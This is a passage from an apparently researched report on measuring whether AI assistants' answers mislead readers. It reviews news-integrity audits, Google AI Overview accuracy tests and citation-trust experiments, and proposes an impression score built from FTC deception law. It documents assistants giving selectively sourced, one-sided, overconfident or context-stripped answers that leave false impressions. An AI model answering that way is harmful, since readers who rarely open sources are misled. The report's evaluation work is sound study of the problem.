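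Zyskind also used AI models as readers. When an answer didn't clearly state that a question was open, the models advised the researcher 84% of the time to explain what the project would add, compared with 23% when the answer was clear. They almost never advised dropping the project, though, and usually still treated the question as open. Such an answer might discourage a person more or less than these results suggest.

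AI readers are fallible too. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that true fragments can lead AI agents to false beliefs.

Recruiting people may not solve the problem, because the result depends on what they are asked. In two studies with 1,500 participants in total, *Machine Bullshit* had people label AI responses for paltering and other kinds of evasive or empty language. Their agreement was low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

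To decide whether a text is "paltering", people need a theory of what counts as misleading, and their theories differ. A copy test like the one for the gym flyer avoids this problem because readers report only what they took the text to mean.

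## Audits of assistants in public use

Benchmarks like MontageLie use texts that researchers wrote for the test. Auditors instead put questions to products such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Google and judge the answers. In one audit, public broadcasters studied answers about the news and included a score that comes fairly close to judging the overall impression an answer gives.

### Journalists judging news answers

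*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For the study, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages without knowing which assistant had written them.

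On each criterion, the journalists recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader".

| Criterion | What the journalists checked | Answers with significant issues | Lowest and highest assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the cited sources support the claims | 31% | 15% and 72% |
| Accuracy | Whether facts and direct quotations are right | 20% | 18% and 22% |
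| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough to understand the answer | 14% | 10% and 23% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer presents someone's opinion as fact | 6% | 6% and 8% |
| Editorializing | Whether the answer adds a judgment that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers using its content | 3% and 11% |

The first key finding in EBU's (2025) press release was that, overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The key findings also included the scores for sourcing and accuracy, but not the one for context.

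Much of the 45% comes from sourcing problems, many of them in Gemini's answers, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many answers mislead. About 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page, which makes an answer hard to check but doesn't give the reader a false belief about the news.

The design of the study may also have made Gemini look worse. The broadcasters began every question with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini credited the broadcaster with information but linked to another organization or to nothing. The EBU and BBC suspect that the request led Gemini to name the broadcaster without actually using it as a source. Most people probably don't add such a request, so the rate in ordinary use could be lower.

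### The score for missing context

The context criterion comes closest to assessing the general impression an answer gives, because the journalists had to consider whether the answer was complete enough not to mislead a non-expert. In the gym example, a journalist might find "refunds are available" accurate and supported by the gym's page, but would probably report a significant problem with context.

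This criterion can catch problems like the one in an answer ChatGPT gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT. Asked whether climate change was getting better, ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 "analyzed" extreme weather events in 2024. According to the source, researchers had recorded 219 disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. A reader of the answer would conclude that climate change played a part in about 11% of the events studied, when the correct figure was 86%. A strict claim check could have caught the word "analyzed", but without that word every number would have been accurate and the sentence would have been just as misleading.

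Copilot answered a Czech question about China's exports by citing an article about a radio debate between two opposing views, but mentioned only one of them. It also had the worst context score, 23%, compared with 10% to 13% for the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers.

The context score doesn't capture every misleading answer. When a German broadcaster asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Copilot wrongly implied that the salute controversy had caused his resignation as an adviser to Donald Trump. The report discusses this error under accuracy. Copilot also told Czech Radio, as a fact, that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview in which a politician gave this as his opinion, so the problem belongs under opinion and fact.

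Some answers with poor context may not give readers a false belief. Copilot called the spread of bird flu "worrying" without explaining how people might catch it. That answer is unhelpful and perhaps alarming, but it isn't clear what false conclusion a reader would draw. The 14% is therefore a rough guide to how many answers misled, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### How consistent the journalists were

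The EBU and BBC gave the journalists written and video briefings with examples of each rating, and each broadcaster's team then checked every significant issue. The EBU and BBC didn't publish how often two journalists gave the same answer the same rating.

Differences between the broadcasters' results suggest that journalists may not have rated answers consistently. The share of answers with significant context issues ranged from 4% to 24%, with about 120 answers per broadcaster. If the true rate had been 14% everywhere, random variation alone would have put most broadcasters between about 8% and 20%. The report accepts that weaker performance by the assistants in some languages and stricter rating by some journalists could both have contributed.

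The broadcasters also have a stake in the results. They want more control over how AI companies use their work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organizations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favoring one company over another, but they could still have judged all four too harshly.

The BBC compared its results with those of a similar study it had run on answers from December 2024. The share with significant context issues fell from 22% of 362 answers to 13% of 237, and the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The assistants probably improved, but the questions may also have been easier. Coordinating so many broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to struggle with.

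In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the study's 2025 results in covering an EBU event. The products those results describe have changed a great deal. OpenAI had already replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in free ChatGPT by October 16, 2025, shortly before the study came out.

### One-sided and overconfident answers

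In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) began by gathering users' complaints. They watched 21 people with technical expertise, in fields such as medicine and meteorology, use Perplexity, Bing Copilot or You.com's assistant and compare it with ordinary Google search. Participants thought aloud as they asked questions about their own fields and then about debated issues, such as "Why should zoos exist?"

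Nineteen of the 21 participants complained that answers to opinionated questions lacked other viewpoints, and 19 complained that the assistants picked selectively from their sources. One participant noticed that a source had "both pros and cons" but the answer used only the arguments that fitted the question. Sixteen found the language too confident. These figures count people who raised a concern, so they don't show what share of the answers had the problem.

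The researchers then turned some of the complaints into automated measures. An answer to a debate question counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for and one against the position in the question. It counts as overconfident if it is one-sided and a judge model also rates the confidence of its language 5 out of 5. The researchers applied the measures to 168 debate questions in August 2024. Between 50% and 80% of the answers were one-sided, depending on the product. Perplexity had the highest share, although it wrote the longest answers.

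A year later, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, used the same questions and measures to test newer products, including deep-research systems. These are their results as of August 27, 2025:

| Product | One-sided answers | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, deep research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| You.com, deep research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity, deep research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
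| GPT-5, web search | 69.7% | 16.4% |
| Gemini, deep research | 80.1% | 11.2% |
| Copilot, Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of Copilot's answers were one-sided, but none counted as overconfident because none reached the top confidence score. The overconfidence measure can therefore reveal little on its own, since someone who read several mildly worded arguments for one position could still conclude that there was little to say for the other.

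The one-sidedness measure doesn't account for why a reader wants the answer. One of the questions is "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A student preparing for a debate might want only the arguments for that position and know that there are others. Someone trying to decide what to believe might take the same answer as confirmation that the matter is settled. Neither study tested what people believed after reading the answers.

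The measure can also pass an answer that leaves a one-sided impression. GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged 142 statements, and one opposing statement would be enough to count as balance. The measure also doesn't compare an answer with its sources, so it can't distinguish an assistant that ignored opposing evidence from one that found none. The participants who opened the sources and saw arguments missing from the answers provide better evidence of selective use, though there were few of them.

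The researchers checked two of the judge model's tasks against human ratings. The correlation was 0.72 for the confidence scores of 100 answers and 0.62 for 100 decisions about whether a source supported a statement. Both papers give the same figures, although the judge was GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025, so Venkit and colleagues may have reused the GPT-4o results. Neither figure covers how the judge labeled statements as for or against, which determines the one-sidedness score.

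### Correct Overviews with unsupported details

The New York Times commissioned the AI startup Oumi to test Google's AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google switched the Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a syndicated copy of the Times article.

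*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that of the 1,609 later Overviews whose sources Oumi could check, only 39% were correct and fully supported by those sources. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

The 52% is the share of right answers that included at least one claim their sources did not support. Oumi judged correctness only on the fact that the question asked for, but judged support on every claim in the Overview. An Overview could give the right date with a good source and still count toward the 52% because of one unsupported extra detail. The sources supported 67% of individual claims.

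That is still far below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for Overviews in March and April 2026. The questions were different, but the method probably explains much of the gap. Many links in Overviews lead to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi checked claims against those passages only, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page's text. A claim whose support was three paragraphs further down would fail Oumi's test but pass theirs. Oumi's test is closer to what someone sees on first following the link, but checking the whole page is a better test of whether it supports the claim at all.

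Oumi also compared the two Gemini versions on 158 questions. The share of Overviews that were correct but had an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Times article describes these as percentages of correct answers, but Webb gives them as percentages of all 158. Among correct answers alone, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large increase, even though the sample is small.

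AI models did most of the judging. Oumi's staff checked small samples by hand, including 25 correct Overviews on which the support judge made almost no mistakes. This result is reassuring, but 25 Overviews are too few to establish a low error rate, and Oumi sells tools for building judges like this one.

Google spokesman Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for on Google. Webb replied that each Gemini model's score on SimpleQA is within about three percentage points of its score on a corrected version that Google made. That largely answers the objection about errors, but not the one about typical searches, since the corrected version uses a subset of the same questions.

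Adriance's second objection also weakens the article's figure of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) calls such totals difficult to determine. Applying a 9% error rate to five trillion searches a year gives about 51 million wrong answers an hour, but this assumes that every search produces an Overview. If only 13.7% of searches did, the rate Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, the total would be about 7 million.

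Like other tests that check claims one at a time, Oumi's could pass the gym answer.

### Health figures without the context to read them

The Guardian reported in 2026 on Google AI Overviews about health that gave figures without the context people needed to interpret them. Google removed some health summaries after an investigation, according to an item listed alongside Landymore's *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*. Such cases can show that the problem occurs in a product people use for medical questions, but not how common it is.

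An invented example shows how an accurate figure can mislead. A woman has a blood test and asks what a normal hemoglobin level is. The Overview gives the usual range for men, copied correctly from a medical page, but doesn't mention that the range for women is lower. She may conclude that her healthy result is a sign of anemia.

Google's search guidelines, as quoted in Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, set a higher standard for topics that could "significantly impact the health, financial stability, or safety of people". The FTC's presumption of materiality reflects a similar judgment that mistakes on such subjects matter more.

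### What expert readers notice and miss

An expert can notice an omission that comparing the answer with its cited page would not reveal. The Italian broadcaster Rai asked Copilot about the recovery of the Bayesian, a sunken superyacht. Copilot left out the death of a diver almost a month earlier, which had badly delayed the operation. The journalist who rated the answer knew about the accident. An automated judge that saw only the answer and its sources would have caught the omission only if one of those sources mentioned it.

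But experts don't read as the public does. Some journalists in the broadcasters' study needed several hours to check one answer. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found the answers convincing at first, and noticed errors and missing nuance only "upon digging deeper". The Supreme Court of Canada rejected this kind of analysis in *Richard v. Time*. To judge the impression an answer gives, the journalist would have to write down what it conveyed before checking it.

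Experts may also object to wording that hardly affects other readers. The Dutch broadcaster NOS criticized ChatGPT for describing measures against climate change as "positive", because readers might attribute that judgment to NOS and doubt its impartiality. The concern is reasonable for a broadcaster, but many readers would probably learn the same facts with or without the word.

Experts can also miss a problem because of what they know. A doctor who reads the hemoglobin answer may recognize the range as the one for men without realizing that the patient won't. An auditor can reduce this risk by specifying the reader in advance. Between May 19 and July 1, 2026, for instance, Common Sense Media tested Google's AI features on accounts set up as children's.

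The choice of questions limits what any of these rates can show about everyday use. The broadcasters picked popular searches on which they had published something, Venkit and colleagues used many questions that lean toward one side, and Oumi used questions designed to be hard. Answers can also vary, and The Star reports that Google may give a correct Overview and then a wrong one for the same question seconds later. To measure how often a product misleads people, an auditor would need a random sample of real questions and several answers to each.

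## Whether readers open the sources, and what citations do to their trust

The FTC's experiments on advertising disclosures showed that a correction can fail even when it appears on the same page as the claim. A correction in a linked source also depends on readers opening the link, and browsing records show they rarely do.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on browsing that 900 American adults agreed to have recorded by an app throughout March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI Overview. They clicked a link inside the Overview on 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an Overview,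 compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% is probably a little low, because Pew counted only the first three links in each Overview. But even if people clicked the uncounted links twice as often as the counted ones, the total would still be only 3%. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see what they produced, so some people may have seen a different Overview or none. The 18% is out of date, because Overviews spread quickly between 2024 and 2025. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) shows this with identical searches run in both years.

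The difference between 8% and 15% doesn't prove that Overviews discourage clicking, because Google shows them for particular kinds of search. Pew's researchers partly addressed this problem in a later analysis of the same records, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which adjusted for the length and phrasing of each search and for each person's habits. People still clicked less when an Overview appeared, though the gap was smaller for longer searches. People who typed a question were more likely to stop browsing even when no Overview appeared, presumably because an ordinary results page can also answer a simple question.

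A field experiment that Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen ran in early 2026 provides better evidence about cause. They gave more than 1,000 people a browser extension that hid Overviews from a randomly chosen group. They report in ProMarket that an Overview cut clicks on unpaid links to other sites by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%. PPC Land reports that Overviews didn't improve people's experience of searching. This is slight evidence against the idea that people click less because an Overview serves them better, but satisfaction doesn't reliably show whether they learned something false.

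There is less evidence about chatbots. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* reports, from a leaked OpenAI file, that ChatGPT displayed links to one popular page 610,775 times and people clicked them 4,238 times, or 0.69%. An answer often displays several links, so the share of answers that lead to a click must be higher. If an answer had ten links and people clicked each at that rate, up to 7% of such answers would lead to a click.

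In *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The actual click rate could still be very low, since someone who opens one link a month could truthfully say yes. Reeves was writing about a study for a publishers' association, whose members lose visitors when people don't click. Comparisons with Google also need care because ChatGPT answers some requests without searching the web (*AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, 2026), and those answers may have no links to open.

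People don't check references much even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine assistants but didn't mention the references to them. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but clicked on them only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time. Twelve students are too few to establish a general rate, though being asked to evaluate the answers should have made them check more than usual.

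### What citations do to trust

Links may also make an answer look reliable to people who never open them. To test this, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant Google results or random ones that the system had found for other participants' questions.

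Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant.

Ding and colleagues write in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves random citations about 0.13 points ahead of none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They don't report a direct test of this difference across all the answers. They also treat each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

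The poorer result for random citations is hard to explain because participants rarely checked the citations. Each one appeared as a number, and participants had to move the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. For the rest, they couldn't tell a random citation from a relevant one, so much of the 0.27-point gap may be a chance difference between the groups. If so, seeing a number was probably enough to raise trust, which would support the abstract's claim after all.

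Participants gave lower ratings to the answers whose citations they checked. They may have checked because they already doubted those answers, or the addresses may have disappointed them. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose which citations to check. They checked citations for fewer than 10% of the answers, but 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

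In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 American adults. The participants read Google's AI-generated answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy, and rated on a 7-point scale how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and biased each answer was. One group saw the answers with working links and another saw them without links. Links had small but statistically significant effects, raising the combined trust score by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12.

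Li and Aral also replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one, which had no significant effect on trust. They conclude that links raise trust even when they are invalid, but they tested only one bad link per answer, and people might react differently if every link failed.

One of their examples is closer to the gym problem. Google's answer about how governments fight inflation included policies for the opposite problem, falling prices, and cited an article titled "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Adding the links significantly raised trust in this answer. Anyone who opened that article could have noticed the mismatch.

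The participants who saw links also spent about six more seconds on each answer and clicked about 0.3 more times per page. Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, so the increase doesn't show how often people opened a source.

Marking doubtful statements changed trust more than adding links did. When Li and Aral highlighted text in colors that showed whether Google had found supporting or conflicting material, trust fell by 0.16 points, and it fell further when they marked only the doubtful statements. Lower trust may be an improvement, but only if the answer is wrong.

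Neither experiment measured what people believed about the subject after reading. One gym member could rate "refunds are available" as completely trustworthy and correctly take it to mean that some members get refunds, while another could give it a middling rating and still expect a refund. Higher trust is a reason to worry that people will believe a misleading answer, but researchers need to ask people what they believe to find out whether they do.

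### Whether people catch wrong answers

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, measured accuracy as well as trust. The researchers had 162 Americans judge 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told a model to write plausible errors. One group could open the full article, another could read three passages that a search tool had selected from it, and a third could read an AI model's explanation of the answer.

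| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as right | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

The estimates in the third row follow from the first two rows. If 30% of answers are wrong and people catch a share c of the wrong ones, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3 × (2c − 1).

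The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who read the AI explanation missed more than half of the wrong answers. They still did fairly well overall because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. An average score can therefore hide a serious failure to catch wrong answers.

This group also trusted the answering AI most. Across all participants, trust in that AI had a correlation of 0.57 with acceptance of its answers. Trust scores therefore partly predict belief, but they are a weak substitute for measuring it.

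The AI explanation may have done unusually badly because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check the answer, but instructed that AI to justify it. A model that looked for errors or argued both sides might have helped more. The search tool chose passages that shared words with the answer, so it could miss a condition stated elsewhere in different words, and these averages don't show that weakness. When the answer was a list or summary, people did somewhat better with the full article than with the passages, though the difference wasn't significant.

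Irons and colleagues discarded responses when participants seemed not to have used the material. Their results therefore show what a source can do for people who open it, which few people do in ordinary use. The errors were also simpler ones that contradicted the page, such as placing a Scottish study in Alberta, Canada. By contrast, a gym member who opens a page to confirm that "refunds are available" will find a sentence about refunds and may stop reading there.

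### Making the sources easier to check

An ordinary citation gives little idea of what the page contains, so Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues (*Attribution Gradients*, 2026) built an interface that reveals the evidence in stages. When a reader clicks a sentence in an answer about scientific research, the system splits it into separate claims and shows how many passages in the cited papers support or contradict each one. The reader can then read those passages, open a paper at the right place with a short explanation alongside, and follow the paper's own citations to earlier studies.

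Fifteen graduate and medical students tried this interface and a standard one, which combined the same kind of answer with a chatbot that answered questions about the cited papers. They had ten minutes with each interface to review the evidence for a different claim, one about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences and the other about how ChatGPT affects the diversity of ideas. They then rewrote each claim from memory to match the evidence, and a grader who didn't know which interface they had used scored the rewritten claims.

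The rewritten claims scored higher with the new interface, averaging 4.13 for factual correctness, compared with 3.07 for the standard one, and 3.93 for describing the effect specifically, compared with 2.60. Eight of the rewritten claims included evidence on both sides, and six of those came from students using the new interface. All six students had deliberately looked at contradicting passages. One participant said that with the standard interface, they had to think of questions from the opposing side themselves.

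The students also recognized more of the evidence afterward (51% of test items compared with 17%). That comparison is biased toward the new interface because, as the researchers acknowledge, they chose the items by using it.

These improvements are large, but they come from a small group of experienced readers whose task was to examine the evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users would click on a sentence. With the standard interface, nearly everyone ignored the answer's citation links and went straight to the chatbot. The prototype was also too slow for public use, and the researchers had to find some of the papers by hand.

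For the gym answer, such an interface could help if it listed the 10-day limit as contradicting "refunds are available". But the system might just as easily classify the limit as support, since it shows that some refunds exist. The member would then have to read the passage closely enough to work out how the limit applies to her.

### What click rates can and cannot show

Low click rates don't prove that answers mislead people. Someone who asks when a shop closes and gets the right time has no reason to open a source. A gym member who wrongly expects a refund after reading an answer may also leave without clicking, and the two look the same in a browsing record. Even when an answer is misleading, a member who ignores its links may not stay misled, because they may already know the gym's rules, ask a follow-up question or go directly to the gym's website.

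Click rates are more informative about how many misled readers a link can correct. If an answer alone would mislead a share m of its readers, a share o of those readers open the linked page, and a share u of those who open it find and understand the correction, the share of all readers still misled is m × (1 − o × u).

Suppose the refund answer would mislead 400 of 1,000 members. If 1% of those 400 open the linked page and all of them understand it, 396 would still be misled. At 12%, the click rate for ChatGPT in the student experiment, 352 would be. At these rates, even a perfectly clear page can correct few of the people misled by a widely read answer.

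The calculation needs the click rate among misled readers, which none of these studies measured. It could be lower than average, since people in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked less when they trusted an answer more. It could also be higher when money or health is at stake, since most of the searches in Pew's records probably mattered less to the people making them than a refund would.

The formula also assumes that the link doesn't affect members who don't open it. If the link misled ten more members by making the answer seem more reliable, that harm would outweigh the benefit of the four corrections.

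### An experiment to measure what a link corrects

To measure the corrective value of a link, researchers could adapt the copy test. For the gym, they could tell participants to imagine that they joined three months ago and want to decide whether to cancel. Each person would see one of these versions, chosen at random:

- the misleading answer without a link
- the same answer with a working link, which people may open or ignore
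- the same answer with the gym's page beside it and an instruction to read both
- an answer that states the 10-day limit at the start

Everyone would then say how much money they expect to get back. Researchers shouldn't ask people to check the answer, because that would encourage them to open the link.

The link's corrective value is the share of people with a false belief in the no-link group minus the share in the working-link group, including those who never opened the link. Comparing people who opened it with people who didn't would exaggerate its value if suspicious people are both more likely to click and less likely to believe the answer. The value could be negative if the link makes people more confident in a false belief but few of them open it.

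The third group would show how much of the problem remains when people read the page. If most of them still expect a refund, the page itself is unclear, and more clicks wouldn't help much. The fourth group is the control.

An experiment with about 400 people per group would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point drop in false beliefs. But if only 1% of people open the link, it can lower false beliefs by at most about 1 point, and detecting that would take nearly 38,000 people per group. A study of ordinary size could therefore rule out a large effect but couldn't prove that the link has none.

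People may behave differently when they imagine a membership than when their own money is involved. Researchers could run a more realistic study with a browser extension like Agarwal and Sen's. They could leave Google's Overviews in place, remove only the links for half of the users, and ask both groups a short question about what they had just learned.

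## Criteria for judging the impression an answer leaves

An evaluator testing whether an answer misleads has to choose which belief to ask about and whose belief counts. American and Canadian judges face the same choices with advertisements, so the evaluator can turn the judges' legal tests into a scoring procedure. No published evaluation seems to have done this for answers with linked sources, so the criteria below are an original proposal, and nobody has tried them on a real assistant.

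### The closest published work

*Privacy Washing* (2026) applies the net impression test to privacy policies that contradict themselves. A company may write that it doesn't sell personal information, which can be literally true under a California privacy law's narrow definition of a sale, while passing customers' identifiers to advertising partners. The method examines only the text, and the paper cites research in which changes to a policy's wording had little influence on people, so a contradiction may mislead fewer people than expected.

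Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic UDAP* (UDAP stands for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices") that American deception law could cover some of the false statements chatbots make. They used the separate ban on unfair practices to develop measurements of lending software, but discussed deception without measuring it.

*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft procedure for auditing AI systems, is the nearest thing to a score for general impressions. The paper applies the procedure to conversational deception, which it defines without reference to intent. A system fails if it conveys something material that conflicts with a set of reference documents or goes beyond them, whether by stating it, implying it or leaving something out. For example, it might tell a user that a plan is approved when the documents make approval conditional on a safety review.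 Incompleteness counts as deception only if it creates a materially misleading overall impression.

Fogliato and colleagues' definition is close to the FTC's, though they based it on measurement research rather than advertising law. They use an AI judge to assess what a conversation conveys, and they give it the reference documents. The judge therefore has information that an ordinary reader doesn't, and nobody asks people what they believed.

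### Turning the legal tests into questions

| Legal element | Question to score | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable or average consumer | Who is asking, and what does she already know about the subject? | The question, the earlier conversation and the product's usual audience |
| Net or general impression | What would she conclude after reading the whole answer once? | Evaluators' predictions, then readers' own replies |
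| Falsity | Do the linked sources support that conclusion? | The full text of the linked pages |
| Disclosure | Is any qualification near the statement it changes, clear to this reader and early enough for her to reach it? | The answer as it appears on her screen |
| Materiality | Would correcting the belief change what she decides or does? | The purpose of the question, or a survey |

The general impression test applies to AI answers almost unchanged. In its 1983 statement, the FTC said it would examine "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". Judging an AI answer likewise means considering it as a whole rather than averaging its claims. The standard for disclosures and the principle that intent is irrelevant also need little adjustment.

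Falsity needs a narrower meaning here than in advertising regulation, where a regulator compares an advertisement with the facts. An evaluator compares what a reader takes away from the answer with the linked pages. This works only if the pages are accurate, which someone has to check separately.

Materiality needs a broader meaning here than the FTC's, which covers what people choose or do about a product. Someone who asks an assistant a question may be deciding whether to see a doctor or how to vote. An evaluator should therefore presume that whatever the person asked about is material, instead of presuming, as the FTC does, that express claims are.

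When judging an advertisement, the FTC considers, among other things, whether the omitted information is available from other sources. For an assistant that links to its sources, it nearly always is, so this factor, taken literally, would count in favor of almost any omission. An evaluator should instead ask how many misled readers would open the source and find the correction.

Three other parts of the 1983 statement don't fit assistants:

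- The FTC generally ignores puffery, but *Artificial Influence* (2023) suggests that people may take "this is the best product ever" much more seriously from an assistant they trust. Readers' replies can show whether they did.
- The FTC is slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to mislead them. People use assistants often too, but they may never find out that an answer misled them.
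- The FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it. An evaluator usually has no way to establish what an assistant intended.

### The scoring procedure

1. Describe the reader in writing before generating the answer. Record her question, her situation, what she knows about the subject and the device she is using.
2. Have at least two people separately read the answer once, without opening the links, and write down what this reader would probably conclude. They shouldn't already know what the sources contain.
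3. Open the sources and mark each takeaway as supported, contradicted or not addressed.
4. Set aside any unsupported takeaway that wouldn't affect a decision.
5. Write a control, which is the same answer with the misleading feature corrected and as little else changed as possible.
6. Show the original to one randomly chosen group of suitable readers and the control to another, with working links in both. Ask first what they took from the answer, then whether they hold the specific belief.
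7. Subtract the control group's result from the other group's, and report the difference beside citation recall and citation precision.

The result could be called the impression score:

impression score = share of readers with the false belief after the answer − share with it after the control

Vague takeaways written in the second step cause problems later. "She can get a refund" could mean that some members can, or that this member can get her joining fee back today. Kekatos and colleagues found that none of the 121 works they reviewed formally specifies how to write a claim in checkable form. They point out that making a sentence understandable on its own doesn't settle which people, period or quantity it covers. An evaluator should specify these in each takeaway.

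The list of criteria should also be short, because each one adds a chance of wrongly failing a good conversation. Fogliato and colleagues give a formula for audits in which a conversation fails if it misses any one criterion. If a judge wrongly fails a good conversation on each criterion with probability α, and the errors are independent, the probability that it fails at least one of k criteria is 1 − (1 − α)^k. At an error rate of 2%, an audit with ten criteria would wrongly fail about 18% of good conversations. Similarly, a survey that tests ten takeaways is more likely to find a difference by chance than a survey that tests one, so the evaluator should name the main takeaway in advance.

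Researchers also have to decide whether readers can look back at the answer. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), which measures what people learn from science news, has readers answer questions before reading, then again afterward without returning to the text. The first round would show how many people already expected a refund before reading the answer. Hiding the answer suits advice that people have to remember, such as which wild mushrooms are safe. Someone cancelling a gym membership may still have the answer open, so a test of that advice should keep it on the screen.

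Surveying readers about thousands of answers is impractical, but the first four steps, which amount to facial analysis, can sort a large batch without a survey. An evaluator can then survey readers about a random sample and any answer whose takeaway the predictors disagree about.

### Scoring the gym answer

The gym member who joined three months ago would probably conclude from the answer that the gym will refund some of their money if they cancel now. The linked page contradicts this belief, the answer doesn't qualify it, and it is material.

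The control replaces only the second sentence. Where the original said that refunds are available, the control says that after three months the gym will refund neither the joining fee nor the dues.

Suppose a researcher asks 200 adults to imagine being this member and shows each of them one version. Of the 100 who read the original, 62 expect a refund, compared with 18 of the 100 in the control group. The impression score is the difference, 44 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32 to 56.

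The table also includes the earlier variation that quotes the 10-day limit only after several paragraphs about the online form. All the survey numbers are invented, and the citation scores are those a lenient judge would give.

| Version of the answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Expect a refund | Impression score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without the limit | 100% | 100% | 62 of 100 | 44 points |
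| Limit quoted after several paragraphs | 100% | 100% | 41 of 100 | 23 points |
| Control | 100% | 100% | 18 of 100 | 0 points, by definition |

The three answers have the same citation score but different impression scores. The impression score would also distinguish an accurate text from one like the false stories in MontageLie, where every event is true but the order is wrong.

The 18 people who misread the control may have skimmed it, or may think that gyms make exceptions for people who complain. Subtracting them is fair to the assistant, but the evaluator should also publish the full 62, because that is how many people in 100 would come away with a false belief.

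The control's wording should be public too. A badly written control that left 50 people expecting a refund would cut the score to 12 points and make the original answer look nearly harmless. For example, a control that stated only the 10-day limit would leave readers to work out that it had passed, and some would get this wrong. The fairest control is the best answer of about the same length that the assistant could have given from the same page.

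### Whether AI models can stand in for readers

Surveys cost more than automated tests, so evaluators will be tempted to ask AI models what a reader would conclude. Researchers call models used this way synthetic respondents, or digital twins when each one imitates a particular person.

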